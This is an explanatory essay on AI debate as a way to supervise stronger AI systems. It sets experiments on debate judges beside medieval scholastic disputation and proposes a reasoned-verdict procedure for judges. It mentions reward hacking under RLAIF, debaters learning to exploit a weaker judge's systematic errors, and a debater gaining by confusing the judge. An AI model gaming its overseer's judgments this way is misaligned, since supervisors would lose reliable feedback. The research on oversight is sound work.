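# Reasoned Verdicts and Winner Selection in AI Debate Judging

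## AI debate and the decision that ends it

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than whoever checks their work. Two AI systems argue for and against an answer to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides who won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It has since become one of the main proposals in scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker supervisor can keep giving useful feedback to a stronger system.

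In AI debate, the only part of the judge's output that counts is usually the name of the winner, sometimes with a probability. By contrast, a master at a medieval university closed a disputation with a determination, in which he gave his own answer and replied to the objections. Whether an AI judge should have to do the same depends on the purpose of its decision, which in turn depends on how the debate game works.

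### The game

In the simplest version of AI debate, two debaters receive a question and each states an answer (they may give the same one). They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole record and picks a winner, following an instruction that can be as simple as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries only to maximise its own chance of winning. The debaters learn by self-play, in which a model repeatedly argues against a copy of itself and reinforcement learning strengthens the behaviour that wins.

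Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, a problem the judge had not thought of. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion may flip at every turn, so the debate should continue until one debater has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind, even if the judge already feels sure.

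The full case for the best destination is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate of this kind follows only one branch. The method depends on two strong opponents choosing the branch that matters. If Alice had answered Bali with "no, Hawaii", Bob should win immediately, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. A debater also needs to refute only one of the opponent's points, even if the opponent made several, which is a much lighter burden than the medieval master's.

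### Why a weaker judge might be enough

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question to be answered separately for each setting, but they give one case where it clearly holds.

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and the judge can only add, subtract and test whether a single number is prime. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob picks again, and after about thirty rounds they disagree over one number, which the judge tests. The judge never needs to be able to count the primes, and Alice's only safe strategy is to give the true total at the start.

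The general form of the argument comes from complexity theory. It replaces the human judge with a fast algorithm H that returns true or false, where "fast" means that its running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the question q. If a single debater offers evidence x and H checks it, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), meaning that there is some x that H accepts. These questions make up the class NP. If an opponent can give one reply y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), and Alice wins if she has an x that H accepts for every possible y. With polynomially many turns, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on running time.

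All of that assumes perfect play and a judge who never errs. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy, and they list the ways a human judge differs from H. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and they may fail to follow a long debate even when they could check each step. The paper's one experiment avoided these difficulties by using an image classifier as the judge. The classifier saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of games. But neither debater could lie about a pixel, whereas debaters who argue in language can make false claims.

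Theorists have continued to refine the rules of debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a recent example, describes a debate protocol as a set of rules that constrain the debaters and specify how the human judge should evaluate their arguments. By that description, requiring the judge to write reasons changes the protocol itself.

### Consultancy, the one-adviser baseline

Experiments on debate usually compare it with consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, while the judge asks questions. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model towards outputs that people rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true answers from convincing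 ones, this training teaches the model to be convincing whether or not it is right.

Their judges had to answer questions about short stories they could not read, relying on human debaters who could quote from the text. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. The difference disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) then used weaker AI models as judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but it clearly beat a judge answering alone only when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not.

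### What the verdict is used for

In the original proposal, the judge's verdict is a training signal. Irving and colleagues note that after training, the system can simply state its answer without a debate. By then, the judge's verdicts have shaped the model through the rewards.

In a Google DeepMind experiment, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*) had Alice solve a mathematics problem and Bob criticise her solution, then sampled a weaker judge model eight times on the same exchange. If six of the eight samples choose Alice, her reward from the judge is 6/8 = 0.75 and Bob's is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The average gives a smoother estimate of how likely the judge is to side with Alice than a single vote, which would give one of them the full reward and the other nothing.

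Each of those eight samples can contain much more than a name, but only the name counts toward the reward. Alice receives 0.75 whether the six samples that chose her checked her algebra line by line or merely repeated her solution approvingly. The other writing can affect training only by changing which name the judge model writes at the end. In the 2023 experiment, human judges also wrote comments to the debaters every round, but each debater's score was log₂ p, where p is the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. A final probability of 0.8 gave a score of about −0.32, whatever the comments contained.

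The verdict can also be used as an answer that someone will act on. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the 2018 proposal as a scheme for safely receiving advice from highly capable AI systems, and a person taking advice wants to know what to do now. Much of the research has focused on using verdicts for training, a pattern that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes in scalable oversight generally.

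Training uses many verdicts, so scattered mistakes largely cancel out. Systematic errors are the dangerous ones, because debaters can learn to trigger them. But someone deciding whether to book the flight to Bali has only one verdict and needs to know whether it is sound. From a figure of 0.75, they could tell that the judge was divided, but not over what.

### Three kinds of judge output

When people say a judge "gives its reasons", they can mean quite different texts. The holiday debate is small enough to show them side by side.

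A bare winner selection reads "Bob", or "Bob, 80%". It names the winning side or the winning answer and stops.

A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards its decision. In the holiday case, it might start by favouring Alaska, turn to the weather and then the passport problem, reject Bali, and return to Bali after Bob's last reply. The developer may show this text or hide it. It is meant to help the model reach a decision, and there is no guarantee that an outsider will find it readable or complete.

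A reasoned verdict is a published text that must give an answer, the grounds for it, and a reply to each material objection raised. An objection is any argument in the debate that would count against the answer if it were sound and went unanswered. Here the verdict might read, "Bali, because it is warmer and the traveller wants warmth. The passport objection fails because expedited service takes two weeks and the trip is a month away."

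The DeepMind judge shows how easy it is to confuse a chain of thought, an explanation and a reasoned verdict. The judge is prompted to think step by step and then name Alice or Bob. It also produces a visible response, separate from its chain of thought; in one experiment, Kenton and colleagues switched off the chain of thought and kept the visible response under fifty words. The visible response often contains an explanation, but the prompt doesn't require a reply to each of Bob's points, so it falls short of a reasoned verdict. Evidence that thinking first makes a judge more accurate is therefore about chains of thought, and does not by itself show that a published verdict would help anyone.

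### Reliability and auditability

The case for a reasoned verdict could rest on either reliability or auditability, and one does not guarantee the other. Reliability is how often the judge's answer is correct, and how stable it is when irrelevant features change, such as which debater spoke first. Auditability is how well someone other than the judge can find an error in a verdict, and how much effort that takes.

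A program as strong as AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught player of board games, could judge a dispute over the best move in a game of Go. It would return only a move, and it would be right far more often than a human expert, but its verdicts would be almost impossible to audit. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can judge the quality of an AlphaZero move without being roughly as strong as AlphaZero, so a novice could not tell the rare bad move from the others.

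The opposite case comes from a comparison run in the DeepMind experiment, where Alice faced the judge with no critic. In the problem she was given, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in numerical order, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top when there is time. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. Alice answered 128, and the judge agreed in several paragraphs that looked careful.

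The answer is wrong because those paragraphs assume that letter 9 arrives after the secretary has typed letter 8, and then takes one fixed place in the order. The secretary may also have typed letter 9 before lunch, or letter 9 may arrive in the afternoon when part of the pile is already gone. If only letter 5 remains from the first seven, the afternoon's order could be 5, or 9 then 5, or 5 then 9. The judge counted only one of these three possibilities. A full count gives 704. The judge also approved Alice's solution even though she had put letter 9 first in the order and the judge put it last.

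A patient reader with no special training can find all of this in the written verdict, which makes the verdict auditable. This wrong verdict comes from late in a training run during which the judge's decisions agreed less and less with the correct answer, though one wrong verdict alone does not make a judge unreliable.

### Where debate stands

Carro, Mester and colleagues reported the most recent large test with human judges in October 2026, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited about 690 people for five experiments and kept the responses of 507 after exclusions, such as for failing an attention check. Two copies of Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.5 debated ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Participants saw two statements, one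 true and one false, chose the one they believed, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the basic debate condition, they then read three rounds of argument and chose again.

Among the 92 judges in the debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Of these judges, 19 switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and 4 switched from right to wrong. Among the 80 judges in the consultancy condition, accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73. The improvement under debate is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is modest. With 92 judges, its margin of error is about ten points either way, a range that includes chance performance. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no domain experts verified them.

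Weaker AI judges showed no comparable gain in most settings. Carro and colleagues tested eight models. Without instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (which could be noise), and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Some gains appeared when the prompt gave the judges a general belief, true for half of them and false for the rest, with Gemini 2.5 Pro rising from 50.3% to 60.1%. Carro and colleagues suggest that models not given a belief already knew most of the answers, so debate could add little. That seems plausible for the stronger models, but it would not explain why Gemma got so much worse.

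Every judge in the single-judge conditions, human or AI, submitted a choice and a confidence score. None had to answer the losing side's arguments in writing, so these figures measure only winner selection.

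## How a scholastic master closed a disputation

A master of theology at the University of Paris in the thirteenth century had to lecture on texts, hold disputations and preach. A disputation was a formal public argument over a set question, and the master who held it normally gave his determination afterwards. Many of the best-known determinations are by Thomas Aquinas, a Dominican friar who taught at Paris from 1252 to 1259 and again from 1268 to 1272.

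### The two sessions

The early university statutes contain very little about how a disputation ran. Montanos Ferrin suggests in *Un aspecto de la actividad escolástica medieval y su regulación universitaria* that everyone knew the routine too well to need it in writing. Historians have to work largely from the texts that masters left behind. Pierre Mandonnet reconstructed the theology faculty's practice in detail, and the Dominican historian Chenu (1963) quotes his account at length.

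In Mandonnet's account, the master chose the question and announced it in advance to the other schools of the faculty. On the day, the other masters and the bachelors (advanced students who taught under a master) gave no lectures, and every bachelor had to attend. The master presided, but his own bachelor acted as respondent and answered the audience's arguments, with the master's help if he got into difficulty. The other masters argued first, then the bachelors, and then sometimes the students. The arguments came in no planned order, and by the end of the morning they were in some disarray.

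Only a master had the right to close a disputation. He did so in a second session, held in his own school on the next day he could lecture. He put the objections into a logical order and gave them a definite wording. He then added a few arguments for the position he was about to take, explained that position at length, and replied to each objection.

Novikoff (2013), in *The Medieval Culture of Disputation*, gives a looser description. One bachelor acted as opponent and another as respondent, and the master usually gave a determination, sometimes only at a later date. Both accounts may be right, because Mandonnet was describing only theology, while Novikoff also covers the other faculties, including the arts faculty that Olga Weijers has studied. Practice also changed over time. In the 1190s Simon of Tournai, one of the first Paris masters whose disputations survive, answered the objections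 himself before giving his solution.

Historians are also unsure when disputing became a regular part of a master's job. Montanos Ferrin, following Bernardo Bazán, thinks this had happened by the end of the twelfth century, partly because the theologian Peter the Chanter was by then listing disputation among a master's tasks. Chenu thinks the first exercises of this kind are hard to date, and is certain only that the duty existed by the middle of the thirteenth century.

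A treatise on fallacies attributed to Aquinas, which Montanos Ferrin quotes, defines a disputation as an act of reasoning by one person towards another to show something proposed. The definition requires an opponent and a respondent, but no master. On this view, two people could complete a disputation on their own, and a master's determination of the question was a further act with its own purpose.

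The gap between the sessions also gave the master time to think. Novikoff retells a fourteenth-century sermon story in which the devil, disguised as a student, defeats Albert the Great, Aquinas's teacher, with three arguments that Albert cannot understand. Albert paces his cell all night until a voice reveals the key to the argument, and he wins the next day. The story is fiction, but its author evidently expected listeners to accept that a great master might need a night to find his reply.

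Around Christmas and Easter each year, a master could hold a quodlibetal disputation, in which the audience chose the questions. *Quodlibet* means "anything you like", and people asked about everything from metaphysics to whether a monk sins by eating meat. Some hoped to trap the master into contradicting himself. Chenu notes that many masters avoided these events, and *Aquinas's Quodlibet XII, qu. 14* adds that colleagues entrusted them only to people of some eminence. Mandonnet credited Aquinas with inventing the quodlibet, a view that *The "Quaestiones Quodlibetales" of St. Thomas Aquinas* repeats, but Novikoff dates its origin to shortly before Aquinas joined the faculty.

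### The written article

The written version of a single question is called an article. It opens with "whether" and gives arguments for one side, usually introduced by "it seems that". One or more arguments "to the contrary" follow. The master's answer begins "I answer that", and the numbered replies come last.

A short article from Aquinas's *Quaestiones Quodlibetales*, in Sandra Edwards's translation, shows how these parts work together. Somebody had asked whether Saint Benedict saw God's essence, meaning God as he is in himself, in a vision in which he saw the whole world. The source for the vision was Pope Gregory the Great. The article gives two arguments that Benedict did see God's essence:

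1. Gregory remarks that all creation looks small to a soul that sees the Creator. To see God is to see his essence, so Benedict saw it.
2. Gregory also writes that Benedict saw the world "in the divine light". God's light is nothing other than God, so Benedict saw God.

The argument to the contrary is a line from John's Gospel, "No man has seen God at any time", with a standard commentary that applies it to anyone living in mortal flesh.

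Aquinas answers that Benedict did not see God's essence. A mind joined to a body can see it only if the person is entirely dead to this life, or so cut off from the senses that he cannot tell whether he is in his body. Benedict was in neither state, because he called someone over to look during the vision.

Aquinas then replies to the first argument that Gregory's remark about creation looking small is a comparison. If those who see God find all creation insignificant, it is no surprise that Benedict, helped by a divine light, saw more than people usually do. To the second argument, Aquinas replies that "the light of God" sometimes means God and sometimes a light that comes from God, as in the psalm "In your light we shall see the light", and that Gregory meant the light that comes from God.

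The second reply depends on the answer before it. The psalm shows that the phrase can have the other meaning, but not that Gregory intended it here. Aquinas reads Gregory this way because he has argued that Benedict was still using his senses. A critic who wanted to reopen the question would therefore know to challenge that argument, for instance by asking whether calling a companion over proves that Benedict was using his senses.

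A master could answer whole positions as well as single arguments. In the *Disputed Questions on Truth* (*De veritate*), Aquinas considers whether God's existence is self-evident, and he first sorts earlier thinkers into three groups. Some held that people can know God's existence only by faith; others, such as Avicenna, that it needs proof; and others, such as Anselm, that nobody can inwardly think it false. Aquinas calls the first opinion obviously false, but he explains that the weakness of many proofs had led some people to conclude that no proof was possible.

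### Solving an objection

Solving an objection requires finding the mistake in its reasoning, not just showing that its conclusion is false. Aristotle made this point in the *Sophistical Refutations*, a work on fallacies that scholars in western Europe recovered in the mid-twelfth century. He wrote that a solution exposes false reasoning by showing what its falsity depends on. His example was Zeno's argument that motion is impossible. Someone could prove ten thousand times that things move without finding the mistake in Zeno's argument, and so without solving it.

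Suppose an objection has two premises, P and Q, and a conclusion C that the master rejects. He has to say which premise is false or, if both are true, why C does not follow from them. The objection may also use a word with two meanings, so that P is true only in one sense and Q only in the other. Benedict's "light of God" is an example. If the phrase means God himself, Gregory never claimed that Benedict saw by it, and if it means a light that comes from God, seeing by it is not seeing God.

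Aquinas asks in one article whether people would have had to believe Christ if he had worked no visible miracles, and he answers one objection by denying a single premise. According to the objection, only a lawmaker or someone above him can change a law. Christ seemed to be changing the Old Law, for example by permitting work on the sabbath, so nobody had to believe him until he proved that he was a lawmaker, and only miracles could prove it. Aquinas replies that scripture and inner inspiration could also have proved it. He doesn't address the rest of the argument, because its conclusion depends on miracles being the only possible proof.

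In an article on whether angels and bodies share the same time, Aquinas rejects the inference instead. The objection is that whatever exists is one, so if there were several times, time would not exist. Aquinas accepts that a thing is one in the same way that it exists. But what exists as a kind only has to be one in kind, so the human species can exist even though there are many men, and time could exist even if there were several times. This reply also distinguishes two senses of "one", so the three methods overlap in practice.

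He applied the same standard to arguments for his own side. Another article asks whether Christ has one sonship or two, since he is the son of both God and Mary. Aquinas concludes that only the relation to God is real in the technical sense, although Christ really is Mary's son. The argument to the contrary also supports a single sonship, on the grounds that a person is one son by having one sonship, and Christ is one son. Aquinas accepts the conclusion but rejects the argument, which he would have had no reason to do if he only wanted to defeat his opponents. He objects that one thing can have more than one attribute, as an apple has both a colour and a taste.

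Chenu admires the masters for rarely rejecting an opposing argument outright. They usually drew a distinction that kept whatever was true in it. This habit is generous, but an ingenious master can use it to save almost any thesis by finding a second meaning for an awkward phrase, a risk Chenu does not discuss. A distinction should therefore have support from outside the argument it answers. The psalm and the evidence about Benedict's senses, for example, supported the distinction about divine light.

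### Aquinas's case for giving reasons

Someone once asked Aquinas whether a master determining a theological question should rely more on reason or on authority, meaning texts such as scripture and the Church Fathers. He replied in Quodlibet IV, question 9, article 3, which McPike (2019) translates in full in *Aquinas on the use of reason vs. authority*. McPike's heading swaps the quodlibet and question numbers; Johnson gives the correct reference in *Therese Bonin posts English translation of Quodlibet IV.9.3*.

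The objection supports authority, on the grounds that the best way to settle a question in any science is from its first principles, and the first principles of theology are articles of faith, which people know through authorities. The argument to the contrary is that a teacher has to refute those who contradict sound doctrine, and reasons do this better than authorities.

Aquinas answers that it depends on what the disputation is for. Some disputations aim to remove doubt about whether something is so. In these, a theologian should use the authorities that his opponent accepts: the Old Testament with Jews, the New Testament with Manicheans, who rejected the Old, and both Testaments with Greek Christians, along with whichever Church Fathers they recognise. If the opponent accepts no authority, he must rely on natural reason. Other disputations, held in the schools, aim to help the listeners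 understand. There the master must give reasons that get to the root of the matter and show how the answer is true. If he cites only authorities, the listener will be certain of the answer but will gain no understanding, and will "depart empty".

In Aquinas's example, the listener who hears only authorities is already sure of the right answer, and reasons would help him understand why it is right. So Aquinas does not claim that giving reasons makes a master more likely to be right. Elsewhere, in a passage quoted in *Aquinas on the epistemology of authority* (2011), he writes that an argument from human authority is the weakest kind and one from divine revelation is the strongest. By that ranking, a master's own word is poor evidence for his conclusion.

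The article also shows that the form did not guarantee a full reply. Aquinas answers its only objection in one line, saying that the response is clear from what he has already said, so readers have to work it out for themselves. Presumably, he would say that the objection holds when the aim is to establish a doctrine but not when the aim is to explain it.

Aquinas makes a different argument, about judging well, in his commentary on Aristotle's *Metaphysics*. At the start of Book III, Aristotle recommends going through a subject's difficulties before trying to resolve them, because nobody can untie a knot without knowing how it is tied. He adds that someone who has heard all the competing arguments, as if they were parties in a lawsuit, can judge better. Aquinas develops the comparison in lecture 1 of his commentary, where he says that a philosopher, like a judge in court, has to hear both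 sides. Chenu traces the scholastic article to this passage in Aristotle. But the comparison supports only the first half of an article, where the arguments on each side appear, because a judge could hear both sides and then announce a decision without replying to either.

### A judge with a side

The master was far from neutral. He had chosen the question (except at a quodlibet), the respondent was his own pupil, and he could step in when the pupil struggled. He gave his answer, the determination, days later in his own school, restating the objections in his own words. Either he or someone in the audience wrote it down later still. Chenu warns that the written text records the determination and is not a transcript of the debate. If a master softened an objection or left it out, a reader might never know.

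Mandonnet describes the objections as directed at the master's thesis, which makes the master sound like a party to the dispute. Chenu insists that the medieval word for objecting meant bringing forward reasons for one side of an open question, and that modern readers are wrong to imagine a thesis under attack. Chenu's view seems right for the opening of a live debate, but the written articles look more like Mandonnet's description. In each of the four articles on Benedict, miracles, time and sonship, the opening arguments favour the side Aquinas goes on to reject.

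A master was not entirely free to misrepresent the other side. His colleagues had made many of the objections themselves, in public, and could recognise a distorted version. According to *Aquinas and the Academic Life*, the system also never let masters "get away with a rapid settlement". A master's determination ended the disputation, but other masters could still attack his answer. John Peckham, who held the Franciscan chair at Paris, criticised Aquinas in front of the assembled masters and bachelors for teaching that a living thing has only one form, which in a human being is the soul. According to Lasorella, in *The Importance of Being Unoriginal*, scholars at Paris and Oxford went on debating Aquinas's ideas after his death, and fellow Dominicans such as Meister Eckhart opposed some of them.

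Church authorities could go further than rival masters and forbid an opinion, so although a master gave real reasons in a determination, he was not free to follow them to every conclusion. In March 1277 Étienne Tempier, the bishop of Paris, condemned 219 propositions, and historians still disagree about how far he was aiming at Aquinas. Masters also had to keep earlier condemnations in mind. In the article on sonship, Aquinas rejects one way of reaching two sonships partly because Church councils had condemned it.

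Many people at the time doubted that disputations served the truth at all. Novikoff quotes the encyclopedist Vincent of Beauvais, who complained that hardly one disputant in thousands was modest and that the rest obscured the truth by fighting over it. In 1317 Pope John XXII argued that an obsession with disputing had produced quarrelsome scholars who wasted their time on useless questions. These critics objected mostly to how people argued and what they argued about, but they did not think a master's determination at the end was enough to correct these faults.

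The master's standing created another difficulty, because the more students trusted a master, the less they needed to be persuaded by his reasons. Chenu describes a determination as an authoritative statement of the doctrine that people had to hold, though a master's authority was less decisive than the Church's. Students could be caught between masters who disagreed, and Aquinas considered in *Quaestiones quodlibetales III, q. 4* whether students are excused from sin if they follow their own teacher's false opinion.

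William of Ockham, a Franciscan philosopher, addressed this problem in the fourteenth century in the prologue to his *Dialogue*, which the British Academy has published online. A student asks his master to set out several opinions on each question, including the master's own, without revealing which one is his. The student respects his teacher so much that, if he knew the teacher's view, he would feel forced to give up his own judgement, and he wants to find out how far the arguments can move him. The master's authority then cannot sway the student, but the student also goes without the master's determination and has to work out alone which objections succeed.

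## What a reasoned verdict in an AI debate would contain

Readers of a scholastic article usually had only the master's wording of the objections. An AI debate leaves a complete transcript, so a reader can compare the judge's verdict with what the debaters wrote. A good specification for the verdict would make that comparison easy.

### The procedure

Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate a question about a promise. Anna promised her dying father she would never sell his piano. He left it to her and her brother jointly, and her brother gave her his half because of the promise. Anna then sells the piano. Whom does she wrong, if anyone?

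Alice answers that Anna wrongs her father. Bob answers that she wrongs nobody, and he raises three objections to Alice's answer:

- O1: The dead feel nothing, so nobody can wrong them.
- O2: Only the person who received a promise can release someone from it. If promises to the dead were binding, Anna would have to keep the piano even if she needed the money for food.
- O3: A wrong needs a victim who exists when it happens, and Anna's father no longer exists.

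Alice replies to O1 that a friend who secretly reads your diary wrongs you even if you never feel a thing (R1). She replies to O2 that any promise can lapse in an emergency, including a promise to a living person whom nobody can reach (R2). She never replies to O3. In the last round, Bob adds that a corpse has no experiences.

To write a reasoned verdict on this debate, the judge would take six steps:

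1. List every objection in the transcript, whichever answer it counts against. The judge should do this before choosing an answer, because otherwise it may list only the objections it can handle.
2. Merge duplicates. Bob's remark about the corpse belongs with O1. O3 has to stay separate, even though it also depends on the father's death, because R1 does nothing to answer it. A judge that merged O1 and O3 would seem to have dealt with both.
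3. Give each objection a disposition, and point to the passage that supports it. The judge can accept the objection, deny a premise, draw a distinction or reject the inference, as a scholastic master could. It can also find the objection not decisive or leave it unresolved. With R1, the judge would reject an inference, since the dead may feel nothing and still suffer a wrong. With R2, it would deny the premise that only a release can end a promise. If the judge uses a reply that neither debater made, it should mark the reply as its own.
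4. State the answer and the grounds for it.
5. List whatever remains unresolved.
6. Give the probability that the answer is correct, which may differ from how clearly one debater beat the other.

### Four grades of output

A judge could do much less than this, or slightly more. Here are four possible outputs for the piano debate, from least to most demanding.

| Grade | What the judge might write |
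|---|---|
| Bare winner | "Alice, 70%." |
| Winner with free-form reasons | "Alice, 70%. Her diary example was persuasive, and Bob repeated himself." |
| Winner with a reply to every objection | "Alice, 60%. O1 fails because people can suffer wrongs they never feel (Alice, round 2). O2 fails because promises lapse in emergencies (Alice, round 2). O3 fails because the victim is the man who asked for the promise while he was alive (my own reply)." |
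| Verdict free to adopt neither answer | "Neither, 65%. O3 defeats Alice's answer, but Bob is wrong that Anna wrongs nobody. Her brother is alive, and he gave up his half because of the promise." |

In *VERDICT*, Kalra and Tang (2025) describe a software library from their company, Haize Labs, for building AI judges. The library's standard debate pipeline returns only the winner.

Free-form reasons give a reader more information, but the judge chooses what to discuss. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a real example. The puzzle was to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each once, and to pick the intermediate result that the solution needs. The answer is 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. Claude Sonnet 4 argued for 3/7. GPT-4o argued for 6 because 3 + 3 = 6, but it never completed a solution.

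The judge, GPT-4o-mini, correctly chose Claude but gave poor reasons. It wrote that "the validity of intermediate results is debatable" and credited GPT-4o with recognising an essential step, even though no combination of 6, 7 and 7 makes 24. If the judge had been required to answer the argument for 6, it would have had to look for such a combination, or readers could have seen that it hadn't looked.

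The fourth grade gives the judge more freedom, but it leaves the debaters no chance to respond to the judge's new answer. Neither debater mentioned Anna's brother, so neither argued that he suffered no wrong. The judge can truthfully report that it has answered every objection to its new answer, because no one raised any. A further round of debate on the new answer would fix this but make the debate longer.

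### Testing a verdict for coherence

A reader can check part of a reasoned verdict without a view on promises or the dead. The verdict lists objections and replies, and the judge's answer should be compatible with them. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) provides a formal way to test this compatibility.

Dung's abstract argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a set of pairs (A, B), each meaning that argument A attacks argument B. The framework does not represent the content of the arguments.

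A set of arguments S defends an argument if something in S attacks each of that argument's attackers. F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. The grounded extension is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S, and it contains what a cautious reasoner would accept. If there are finitely many arguments, one can find it by starting from the empty set, E₀ = ∅, and calculating Eₖ₊₁ = F(Eₖ) until nothing changes. The first step accepts every argument that nothing attacks, the next adds every argument that those defend, and so on. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) uses this calculation in methods for decisions by language models.

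In the piano debate, call Alice's answer the thesis, T. O1, O2 and O3 each attack T. R1 attacks O1, R2 attacks O2, and nothing attacks O3. The calculation is short:

- E₁ = {R1, R2, O3}, the arguments that nothing attacks.
- E₂ = {R1, R2, O3}, so the calculation stops.

T is missing because nothing in the set attacks O3. A judge that leaves O3 unanswered therefore cannot coherently adopt Alice's answer. It could still name Alice the winner, perhaps because she answered two of the three objections while Bob wasted a round repeating himself. Someone who saw only the word "Alice" would not know that an objection to her answer still stood.

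Now add R3, the reply that the victim is the living man who asked for the promise. Friday's weather can make Monday's forecast wrong, and in the same way a later sale can defeat a wish that he had while he was alive. R3 attacks O3, and nothing attacks R3:

- E₁ = {R1, R2, R3}.
- E₂ = {R1, R2, R3, T}.
- E₃ = {R1, R2, R3, T}, so the calculation stops.

T is accepted again. The same calculation shows why the procedure treats acceptance and rejection differently. A judge needs a reply to every objection before it can accept T, so one objection that still stands is enough to reject it.

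The judge may also think that O3 and R3 are equally strong. It can represent this by having each attack the other. The grounded extension then shrinks to {R1, R2}, which contains neither T nor O3, and the judge should list O3 as unresolved. Dung's well-known example of such a standoff is about Richard Nixon. Nixon was a Republican, so he was presumably not a pacifist, but he was also a Quaker, so he presumably was one. The two arguments attack each other, so the grounded extension is empty.

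Coherence of this kind is a low standard. If R3 were only the sentence "Bob is mistaken", it would restore T just as well. Dstl's *dung framework*, a guide from a British government defence laboratory, describes argumentation as "about consistency rather than truth". The test can catch a judge that leaves an objection unanswered, but not one that answers it badly. It also relies on the judge's own list of arguments, so a judge that left O3 out of the verdict would pass unless the reader checked the transcript.

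### Objections that hardly matter

Because the framework ignores content, a trivial objection can also defeat T. Suppose Bob adds O4, that Anna's father played the piano badly. If nobody replies, O4 enters the grounded extension and T drops out. The judge can deal with O4 by denying that it attacks T. But some objections do count against an answer, if only slightly. Bob might say that the father was tired when he asked for the promise and perhaps did not mean "never" literally. The judge would want to call this objection "not decisive", which Dung's basic framework cannot express.

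The usual remedy is to give arguments weights. In *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics*, Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) extract the arguments from the raw text of a debate and link those that attack or support one another. They give each argument an initial strength that reflects its plausibility, then calculate adjusted strengths that account for the links. Software can therefore already attempt both the extraction and weighing steps of a reasoned verdict.

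A very simple rule illustrates how weights help. It multiplies an argument's strength by one minus the strength of each attacker. If T starts at 0.8 and the only unanswered objection has a strength of 0.05, T ends at 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. If the objection's strength is 0.7, T ends at 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. These results are not probabilities that T is true, and a different rule would give different numbers.

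Weights also let a judge dismiss an objection without answering it, for example by assigning O3 a strength of 0.05 and keeping T. A judge that finds an objection not decisive should therefore give a reason as well as a number, such as that T would still hold if the objection were true. Without a reason, readers can't examine or dispute why the judge gave the objection so little weight.

### The better argument and the true answer

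Alice could have made reply R3 but didn't. Whether the judge may supply it for her depends on whether the judge has to decide who argued better or what is true.

A judge who is scoring the debaters' performance should not let a debater win on an argument she never made. But if someone is going to act on the answer, it would be a mistake to ignore a good reply just because the debater missed it. The instructions for AI judges vary on this point. Irving and colleagues suggested rewarding the debater who said the most useful true thing, while the judge in Kalra and Tang's pipeline looks for the most convincing argument.

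A reasoned verdict can serve both purposes if the judge marks which replies are its own. A reader who wants to know who argued better can then delete R3 and repeat the calculation, and T drops out again. R3 also warrants caution because the judge may be weaker than the debaters, and Bob had no chance to attack a reply that appeared only in the verdict.

Rejecting one debater's answer does not establish the other's. O3 may show that Anna cannot wrong her father, but it does not show that she wrongs nobody. A judge interested only in the truth should be free to conclude that she wrongs her brother instead. That freedom causes a problem when the verdict is also a training signal, because debate normally divides a fixed reward between two debaters.

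Suppose the judge model reads the piano debate eight times and chooses Alice four times, Bob once and neither three times. Trainers could count each "neither" as half a win for both sides, giving Alice 5.5/8, or about 0.69, and Bob 2.5/8, or about 0.31. The rewards would still add to 1, but a debater who expects to lose could gain by confusing the judge into choosing neither. If each "neither" instead counted as zero for both sides, Alice would receive 0.5 and Bob 0.125, and both would have a reason to keep quiet about the brother. Some training trials have allowed draws, but a draw alone does not reward anyone for finding the third answer.

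A cleaner solution is for the judge to give its own answer to whoever needs it and separately say, for the reward, which debater's answer was better. If debaters choose their own answers at the start, one of them could later learn to propose the brother and win, which neither can do if the experimenter assigns the answers.

### The nearest existing practices

No published protocol for AI debate seems to require the full procedure. The closest instructions are based on competitive debating, where judges often give a "reason for decision", an account of the arguments that settled the debate. Many also follow the convention that a team concedes any argument it "drops", or fails to answer.

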